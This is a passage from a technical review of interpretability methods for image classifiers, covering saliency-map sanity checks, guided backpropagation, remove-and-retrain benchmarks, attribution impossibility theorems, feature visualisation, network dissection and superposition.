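The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from a trained network and from the same architecture with completely random weights.

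For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. It stayed high when signs were ignored, and the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages. The outline persists because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input. In a picture of a digit on a black background, for example, the input is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the map will show the digit for any weights. A computer that compares the signs can tell the trained network from the random one, but a person looking at the picture may not be able to.

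These tests establish that a map depends on the trained weights, the first of the six claims in the previous section, but not that it describes their effect correctly. A method that reversed a perfect map, giving the important pixels the lowest scores, would also pass.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out where the drawings come from. Their explanation also covers the deconvnet that Zeiler and Fergus used. The methods differ in when they let a value pass back through a ReLU:

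| Method | The value passes back if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the ReLU's input was positive |
| Deconvnet | the value itself is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both are true |

For example, suppose an image patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and a layer has four filters with arbitrary weights: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive result on this patch, so only these two get through the ReLU. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded, using only positive coefficients. With equal coefficients, their average is (1, 0), which is the patch itself. Random filters that respond to a patch all have a positive component in its direction, and averaging them cancels out the other components.

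The plain gradient also allows negative coefficients. With coefficients of 1 and −1, the same two filters give (0, 2), which does not resemble the patch. A deconvnet without pooling keeps the coefficients positive, but they do not depend on which filters responded, and the average of all four filters is (0, 0).

Nie and colleagues proved the general version for a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters. In such a network, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever label the user asks about. About a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Plain gradients and deconvnets return noise in the same network. With max pooling, however, the deconvnet also recovers much of the image, though never perfectly. The recorded switches mostly point to positions where a filter responded,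 which is the information guided backpropagation gets from the ReLUs. The argument extends to deeper random networks.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to trained networks, but the same symptom appeared in a trained VGG-16, one of Simonyan and Zisserman's networks. For a photograph of a tabby cat, its gradient maps differed greatly between labels, while its deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, so the latter two can't show why the network preferred "tabby" to another label.

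This weakens the evidence from Zeiler and Fergus's pictures but does not eliminate it. Nie and colleagues started from label scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from single activations inside the network, and their reconstructions did differ between channels. But some of the detail that made those reconstructions convincing probably came from the photographs through the switches.

### When the photographs decide the outcome

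The weight test assumes that a trained network and a random one should produce different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that whether the maps should differ depends on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so both networks respond to it, and a correct map for either would highlight it. If the two maps agree, the cause may be the dataset rather than the method. ImageNet photographs, most of which show one object near the centre, may have the same problem.

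They therefore designed tasks in which they knew where the correct maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. In another, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by the photograph that came from a fixed group of five classes. Their network was about 77% accurate.

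Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label when the network was trained, and both objects when the network was random. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the original test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other and may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

Their evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, so we can't tell from them how reliably guided backpropagation picks out the right object. The maps are compatible with Nie and colleagues' theorem, which concerns random weights. Training may remove the positive connections between the baboon and the label "espresso", so that guided backpropagation redraws only the espresso. But if a photograph shows a single object and the map shows the same object, a random network might still have produced much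 the same map.

### Removing the important pixels

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map scores highest and measure how much accuracy the network loses. But the network may fail only because it wasn't trained on images with such damage, which is also a problem with the grey square in Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion tests. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph, a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% accuracy to about 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, which showed that most of the information was still there.

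In their benchmark, remove-and-retrain, they tested a method by computing its map for every training and test image, replacing the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and training five networks from scratch on the altered images. If the maps had found the informative pixels, these networks should do badly. As controls, they chose which pixels to remove without using a trained network, either at random or by edge strength, measured with a fixed filter (the Sobel filter).

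These are the accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed, on ImageNet and on Birdsnap, a set of photographs of bird species. A lower accuracy indicates a better method.

| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% |
| Random choice | 63.53% | 38.12% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% |
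| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.09% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on Birdsnap, where networks lost less than two points of accuracy after Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels that it scored highest. SmoothGrad-squared, which squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than anything else. Part of the difference comes from the signs, because a ranking by signed score puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom, although they may matter as much as positive ones. Squaring alone brought the basic methods slightly ahead of random choice. Squaring and averaging together brought much larger gains, which Hooker and colleagues left unexplained. They noticed that the two successful methods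 seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

That observation may be most of the answer. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a new network can fill scattered gaps from the pixels around them, but it can't reconstruct a missing bird. There are hints of this in two other studies, both of which used the small images of CIFAR-10. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM, which produces soft blobs, was among the best methods, while integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar result and attributed Grad-CAM's slight lead over its own method to smoothness. When the researchers smoothed their own maps, the lead disappeared.

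Song, Cha and Seo tested this suspicion directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; revised version presented at a 2026 workshop). Without using any heat map, they removed half of each photograph in a set covering 200 bird species. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the removed half consisted of random single pixels, but 28.2% accurate when it was one random rectangle. By the benchmark's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation because removing it lowered accuracy more, yet it contains no information about any network.

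They then blurred real heat maps, using either a Gaussian filter or one that replaces each score with the largest score nearby. Neither filter uses the photograph or the network, so neither can add information about what the network does. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, Gaussian blurring improved the benchmark score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other filter in 74. A later variant of the benchmark, designed to reduce such side effects, had the same weakness. Grad-CAM was the exception, with inconsistent results, because its maps are already coarse.

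Song and colleagues give a two-pixel example in which a map can get the best possible result whatever the network does. Suppose the label always equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is noise. An accurate map of a badly trained network might give the second pixel the higher score. Removing that pixel would leave the label easy to predict, so the map would do badly on the benchmark. A map that always gives the first pixel the higher score would get the best possible result, even if the network ignored that pixel. The benchmark rewards maps for finding information about the label in the data, and it tests a retrained network rather than the one the map was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged this change of network as a limitation. They may therefore have rated the basic methods too low and VarGrad too high. Song and colleagues advise publishing a measure of each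 map's smoothness next to its score.

### What the scores cannot settle

Experiments can't rule out that a better formula would succeed, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no formula in one large family will, at least without further assumptions. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others.

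Suppose that a user wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. The model from the start of this section, with two others, shows why a complete method may not help:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated gradients score at 2 | Plain gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

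With only one input, completeness requires the score to equal the output at x = 2 minus the output at the baseline. All three models therefore get a score of 1, although near x = 2 one is flat, one rises and one falls. Because the score depends on the output at a distant baseline, it doesn't show how the output changes near x = 2, which is what the user asked about.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of features. They make two assumptions:

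- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about. A black baseline image usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any specified way near the present value and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet it.

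Now let a user look at the score and decide between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that one is true, each in the worst case over all models in the class. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

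No rule for reading the score can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The proof constructs two models that have the same score but differ in the property the user wants to test.

This result concerns the worst case, and a network trained on photographs is not an arbitrary function, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten CNNs on each of three image datasets, including CIFAR-10. They used the scores of single pixels to predict whether brightening the pixel would raise the output and whether changing it would affect the output much. The predictions were close to guessing for integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. This is a harsh test, because people read heat maps by region and one pixel seldom matters, but the theorem also extends to groups of features.

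The theorem doesn't rule out every method. In the table above, the plain gradient distinguishes the three models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can for sufficiently small changes. All the usual methods correctly describe a model that is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which isn't complete because its ReLU discards whatever counts against the label, but that doesn't show that Grad-CAM works. The user can also always change the input and run the network again. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on it more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the output can't change faster than a known rate. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The researchers advise deciding exactly what you want to know and testing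 that.

Correlated features are another problem for heat maps. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually fails even on some very simple functions of one correlated group, and proposes scoring groups instead. This suits photographs, where an object such as a wheel covers many similar pixels. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rank the same features differently. Its examples are decision trees and linear models, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated.

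### Dead salmon and rival explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "activity" linked to the people's emotions because the researchers had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, argues that interpretation methods often produce similar false findings in networks that have learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues' X-ray map is one example.

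The remedy it proposes is to treat randomised networks as a null model, meaning a stand-in for the possibility that there is nothing to find. The researcher chooses a measure of how good an explanation is, applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised copies, and counts how many copies do at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

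If none of 20 randomised copies matches the trained network, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. The choice of null can change the conclusion. In an experiment with the language model BERT, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer far more accurately than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in randomised copies.

For a heat map, the measure could be the correlation between its scores and the effects of changing each region. But a random network also responds to some regions more than others, and a faithful map would report those regions correctly, so a good result on a random network may mean only that the method works. Testing whether a map reflects training requires comparing maps from the trained and random networks on images where they ought to differ, as Yona and Greenfeld did.

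*The Dead Salmons* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong, and each has a counterpart in heat maps:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the sample of data or the settings, as when integrated gradients gives a different map for a different baseline.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. One score per region can't express "either wheel is enough".
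- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between the measurement and the claim: a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but someone reports it as the effect of removing the object.

Larger samples reduce estimation error, and tests with randomised networks expose many mismatches. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems because more data of the same kind can't solve it. A related weakness is that people can alter an image to change its heat map without changing the prediction.

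Its minimal example also works with the two wheels from the previous section. Suppose again that either wheel is enough for the answer "car", and that every photograph of a car shows both. Then "it uses the front wheel", "it uses the back wheel" and "it uses either" all predict the network's answer correctly on every photograph. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right, because the first two are equally simple. New photographs of the same kind won't settle it either.

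The explanations differ only in their predictions for altered photographs. If the network used only one wheel, covering that wheel would change its answer. Covering either wheel alone changes nothing, which rules out both of the simple explanations, but covering both changes the answer, so the wheels do matter. In this example we knew which parts to cover. In a real network, the alternatives may be spread over many channels and may depend on the photograph, and nobody has a general way to find the alterations that would distinguish them.

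## Does a synthesised image show what a unit detects in photographs?

A heat map covers one photograph at a time. To find out what a unit responds to in general, researchers often synthesise an image that activates it as strongly as possible. If a channel responds to photographs of cows on grass, such an image might show whether the cow or the grass causes the response. But the network may process a synthesised image quite differently from a photograph.

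### Climbing the gradient

The usual method, activation maximisation, uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, as the simplest heat maps do. It keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the unit's activation. If h(x) is the activation for image *x*, the goal is

x* = argmax_x h(x)

For a channel, *h* is usually the average over all positions. For a label, *Learned Features* recommends the score before the softmax.

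The edge detector from the first section, with weights of −1, 0 and 1 in each row, makes a simple example. Suppose that pixel values can range from 1 to 9 and that the image starts as noise:

```
starting noise       after enough steps
5  3  6              1  3  9
4  7  5              1  7  9
6  2  4              1  2  9
```

The gradient for each pixel is the filter weight applied to it, so the left column falls to 1, the right column rises to 9, and the output rises from 0 to 24. The resulting image shows the edge that the filter detects. The middle column keeps its original noise because the filter weights there are zero.

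In a deep network, the gradient changes as ReLUs switch on and off, so each step needs a new gradient calculation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) started from random noise and took 2,000 steps to visualise output units of the classifier Inception-V3.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), for networks trained without labels. They hoped the image would be a "good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", but doubted that units in higher layers would still have simple pictures once networks were trained on larger images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to CNNs.

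Searching a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most would be easier than synthesising an image. But *Learned Features* points out that if those photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, we can't tell which of the two activates the unit. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, whose article *Feature Visualization* (2017) established the standard method for synthesising images, argued that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations".

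### What the regularisers are for

Without further constraints, the result is often a fine, noisy pattern. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likens these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) therefore added several regularisers, which are penalties or restrictions that favour more natural images. With a penalty R(x) of strength λ, the goal becomes

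x* = argmax_x [h(x) − λR(x)]

These are the main kinds:

| Regulariser | How it works | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on pixel size | Subtracts the sum of squared pixel values | Avoids extreme values |
| Total variation | Subtracts a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels | Reduces grain |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step | Removes patterns that work only in one exact position |
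| Fourier parameterisation | Adjusts waves instead of pixels | Weakens very fine detail |
| MACO | Fixes the strength of each wave | Keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail found in photographs |
| Learned prior | Uses an image generator | Makes the image realistic |

The Fourier methods treat an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The 2017 recipe adjusts both. MACO, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets the magnitudes to values typical of photographs and adjusts only the phases. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so the optimiser can't fill the image with them. It can only shift the waves until their crests line up into edges and shapes. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a classifier's decisions.

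It is hard to tell how much MACO helps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares it with the 2017 recipe on three scores, but says that no single score is sufficient. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested whether networks could recognise visualisations of their own output units. ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 29% of the MACO images and 21% of those from the 2017 recipe, while DenseNet-121 did so for 9% of the MACO images and 16% of the others. A network can mislabel an image made to raise its "tiger" score because the image may raise another label's score even more.

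Every regulariser also adds its own structure to the image. In the edge example, a light penalty on squared differences between neighbours would set the whole middle column to 5, halfway between 1 and 9. The picture would then show a smooth ramp, although the filter doesn't respond to the middle column. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that the image mixes what the unit detects with what the regulariser imposes.

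### Comparing the paths through the network

If a cat visualisation shows what a network detects in photographs of cats, the visualisation and the photographs should activate much the same units in earlier layers, such as those for paws or fur. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used this as a sanity check in *Don't trust your eyes*. They visualised units in the last layer of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, because each of those units stands for a known label. They chose ten labels at random and made ten visualisations of each with the 2017 recipe.

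At each of 138 layers and sublayers, they calculated the rank correlation between the activity that two images produced. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample. They then rescaled the result for each layer:

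similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Suppose that photographs of cats correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0.30 with photographs of other things. A cat visualisation that correlates with the cat photographs at 0.32 then has a similarity of (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1, on a scale where 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would and 1 means it resembles them as much as another cat photograph would.

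The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. It rose only in the last third, where some agreement is expected because the image was optimised to activate a unit in the last layer. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The mismatch continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. A mismatch in the early layers alone might have been harmless, since a useful visualisation can have odd colours or textures.

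Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would do as badly by repeating the comparison with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard models, and NINCO contains only objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from either set still resembled each other much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, although the visualisations may simply be much stranger than any photograph.

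Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from last-layer units in one network, visualised with one method. Researchers mostly want to visualise units in the middle layers, where nobody knows in advance what a unit detects. These units are closer to the pixels, so there are fewer layers in which the processing of synthesised images and photographs could diverge. The correlation also appears to compare activity position by position, so a visualisation that repeats a cat's face across the picture might score low because it activates the right channels in the wrong places. Averaging each channel over its positions before computing the correlation would show how much this matters.

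An experiment with image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content, supports the same conclusion. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) started from a white canvas and optimised a few sparse marks until the encoder rated the image as very similar to a target. Blending in a real photograph of the target often made the similarity drop sharply, and it recovered only when the photograph dominated. If the marks were a faint version of the real object, the similarity should have stayed high. The encoder can evidently produce the same result in two separate ways, though this experiment tested whole encoders rather than single units.

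A visualisation could pass the path comparison and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass easily, but it could lead someone to mistake the unit for a cow detector.

### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can edit a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while hardly changing how it treats photographs. They proved that even a better visualisation method can't guarantee a reliable answer about what a unit detects in photographs if it provides only the images that activate the unit most and least.

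Suppose that *x* is the fraction of a picture that grass covers, and that two units respond to it as follows:

f₁(x) = 0.1 + 1.6 × max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 0.9 − 1.6 × max(0, 0.5 − x)

| Grass in the picture | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second unit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both units output their minimum, 0.1, when the picture has no grass and their maximum, 0.9, when it is all grass, so a perfect visualisation would give the same two pictures for both. (The flat parts create ties, but a very slight slope would remove them.) When grass covers half the picture, the first unit outputs 0.1 and the second 0.9. Someone who has seen only the visualisations can do no better than predict 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for either unit. Most photographs of cows are in this middle range.

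The general version of the theorem covers any rule the user might apply to the two extreme images and their activations. A user who always predicts the midpoint between the minimum and maximum activation is wrong by at most half the range. For every rule and every function in a broad class, there is another function in the class with the same visualisation on which the rule's worst error is at least that large. The visualisation therefore cannot guarantee the user a smaller worst error than always predicting the midpoint.

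Knowing more about the unit might help, so Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly strong assumptions about it. "Yes" in this table means that the prediction works for every function of that kind.

| What we know about the function | Can we predict its output, even roughly? | Can we tell whether the output is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
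| It is a network with the lowest possible expected loss on some data | No | No |
| Its output can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as its inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
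| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Some of these assumptions help a little. For convex functions, the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half. A limit on the slope can rule out functions like the two above, whose steepest slope of 1.6 is twice their average slope.

Synthesised images can be ambiguous even when a unit computes only a weighted sum. Suppose that one unit outputs 0.1 + 0.8 × grass and another outputs 0.9 − 0.8 × sand, where each input runs from 0 to 1. A picture with plenty of grass and no sand gives 0.9 for both units, and one with plenty of sand and no grass gives 0.1 for both. The same two images can therefore serve as the visualisation of either unit, although the first responds to grass and the second only to the absence of sand. A picture with plenty of both would give 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for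 the second. An engineer who wanted to make a cow detector depend less on the background would need to know which of the two units they were dealing with.

Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about heat maps, this is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading cases exist, but not how often training produces them. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn easily, so we can't dismiss them as contrived. But the visualisations of real units may tend to match what those units detect in photographs, which would explain why people given visualisations can beat chance at predicting which photographs activate a unit. Geirhos and colleagues leave the typical case as an open problem, and point out that an observer can't know in advance whether a particular unit is misleading.

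The theorem assumes that the method finds the true maximum, but MACO often does not. Görgün and colleagues visualised 90 units inside a ResNet-50 and compared the activations with those from the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The photograph activated the unit more strongly than the MACO image in about three quarters of the comparisons.

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they later recommended showing real examples alongside it. Real photographs pass the path comparison by definition. But the theorem still applies to a set containing only the photographs with the highest activation, because two units can share their top five and differ on the rest. The two units in the grass example differ most at moderate activations, which suggests adding photographs from that range. Geirhos and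 colleagues advise using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### Newer methods

They also asked anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the path comparison on it, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so. Its method starts from a photograph instead of noise, and raises the unit's activation while penalising any departure from the photograph's activity in an early layer. In a picture of a barber's shop that the network had labelled as a truck, the method exaggerated a wrinkled curtain until it looked like the side of a truck.

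On Inception-V1, conventional visualisations again did badly. The accentuated images passed, and correlated with photographs of their class even better than the photographs did with each other. This is partly built into the method, which starts on a natural path and uses the penalty to stay there. Without the penalty, the images behaved more like conventional visualisations. With a very strong penalty, they matched natural images well in early layers but worse in later ones.

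Accentuation can also add things the network never detected. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, features of a bus appeared, although "school bus" was among the labels the iguana suppressed most. They therefore recommend showing only the regions a heat map marks as important, which makes the explanation depend on the heat map's accuracy.

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, adjusts an image until the values in each channel have the same distribution as in about 50 reference photographs, instead of maximising activation. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of the resulting class images correctly. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, classified 67% of them correctly, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. In the second-to-last layer of the network being visualised, VITAL's pictures of dogs fell among the photographs of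 the right breeds, while images from the 2017 recipe were far from all the photographs.

These results suggest that VITAL would do well on a path comparison, but that comparison would be a weak test of a method that copies the activity of photographs. Copying also brings back the problem that synthesis was supposed to solve. If the reference photographs all show animals on grass, the image will tend to include grass whether or not the unit responds to it. Görgün and colleagues recognise this, and for units inside the network they weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. But the relevance scores come from a heat-map method, which also needs evidence that it is faithful.

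Zhou and colleagues object to maximisation because an extreme case is rarely typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but in practice we would never see it. A typical sequence has about 60. They propose drawing samples from a distribution that favours high activation without demanding the maximum:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(βh(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the image among natural images, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose that 90% of images contain no grass, 9% some and 1% a lot, and that a unit's activations for these three groups are 0, 1 and 2. If β is 3, the samples would be 13% images with no grass, 27% with some and 60% with a lot, so they would include moderate activations as well as high ones.

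Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and they nudge the image towards higher activation at each step. For 100 random features of the vision model DINOv3, the method's images scored better than MACO's on automatic measures of image quality at about the same activation, and raters found them clearer. These results show how natural and understandable the images are, but they don't establish that the network processes them as it does photographs.

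A strong image generator also makes it harder to tell whether the content of a picture came from the unit or the generator. *DEXTER* (2025) steers a text-to-image model towards chosen neurons by adjusting its prompt, so the picture depends on what the generator associates with the prompt. Zhou and colleagues kept one feature's activation between about 16 and 18 while increasing the influence of a text prompt, and the pictures changed completely. They also concede that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural to people. If a unit responds to a texture that never occurs alone in photographs, the generator may well draw a whole animal around it.

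## Is a single unit the right thing to explain?

Most of the pictures in the previous section show what activates a single unit. Units are an obvious choice because a program can list them, but gradient descent doesn't force a network to give each feature its own unit. A later layer can compute "cow" from a weighted sum of forty channels as easily as from one. An engineer who wants a network to stop relying on grass therefore needs to know whether one channel represents grass or whether the representation is spread over channels that also respond to other things.

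### Matching units to named concepts

Zeiler and Fergus described their channels by looking at nine pictures of each. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a score. They gathered about 63,000 images in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, in many cases pixel by pixel. For each unit, the computer then does the following:

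1. It runs every image through the network and finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over the whole collection.
2. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level as active.
3. It compares the active pixels with the pixels that people labelled with each concept.

The score is called intersection over union, again counted over the whole collection:

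IoU = (pixels that are both active and labelled) / (pixels that are active, labelled or both)

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, people labelled 3,000 pixels as grass, and 400 pixels are in both groups. The score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04.

This threshold is very low because a unit can score poorly even when it responds only to the concept. If grass covers 5% of all pixels, a unit that is active on only 0.5% of them can score at most 0.1. But the low threshold also admits loose matches. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and 3,000 pixels are labelled as grass, an overlap of 154 is enough to call it a "grass detector", even though about 85% of its strongest activity falls on other things. The result also depends on the list of concepts, because a unit that responds to something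 nobody labelled will either match nothing or get the name of whichever labelled thing overlaps with it most.

In networks like AlexNet, the detectors found in the early layers were mainly for colours and textures, and most object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer. This agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in their pictures.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether units match concepts any better than arbitrary combinations of units do. They rotated the axes of a layer, which means replacing the values of its channels with the same number of weighted mixtures. A rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation recovers the original values exactly. For example, if one channel responds to cats and another to cars, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

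new channel 1 = 0.71 × cat + 0.71 × car

new channel 2 = 0.71 × car − 0.71 × cat

The first new channel responds to both cats and cars, although each original channel was easy to describe. When Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell steeply.

Training therefore aligns units with nameable concepts much more often than chance would, probably because a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives a unit's own axis a role in the computation that a random mixture of units lacks. But random directions are a weak baseline, and beating them doesn't show whether some other set of directions would match concepts even better, or whether a unit that matches one concept also responds to others.

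### Cat faces and car fronts

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the units of InceptionV1, which Szegedy and colleagues had called GoogLeNet. They wanted to trace circuits, which are groups of connected units that together compute something recognisable. Unit 55 in a late layer, 4e, responded strongly to both cat faces and car fronts. Olah and colleagues considered whether the unit detected some property that cats and cars share, but rejected the idea because the unit's visualisation showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

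A polysemantic unit responds to several things that seem unrelated. Such units make circuits much harder to follow. If unit 55 responds to both cats and cars and has a large weight to some unit in the next layer, a reader can't tell whether the connection concerns cats, cars or both.

One layer of InceptionV1 had a clear car detector, but the next layer seemed to spread the car feature over units that mostly detected dogs. This suggested how polysemantic units might arise. Olah and colleagues proposed that a network may hold more features than it has units because features can share units, an idea now called the superposition hypothesis.

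A small invented example shows how sharing could work. Four units can hold six features if each feature activates a different pair:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 is hard to interpret on its own because it responds to cat faces, car fronts and boats, but the next layer can still detect a cat face by computing max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1). This gives 1 for a cat face and 0 for any of the other five features on its own. The scheme fails if a photograph contains both a cat face and a bridge, because all four units then output 1, and so do the detectors for all six features. Sharing units therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together, as with cat faces and car fronts.

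If real networks work like this, even an accurate description of unit 1 is of little use. *Zoom In* expressed the hope that researchers could "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic units into pure features, or train networks without such units.

### Unmixing a layer with a sparse autoencoder

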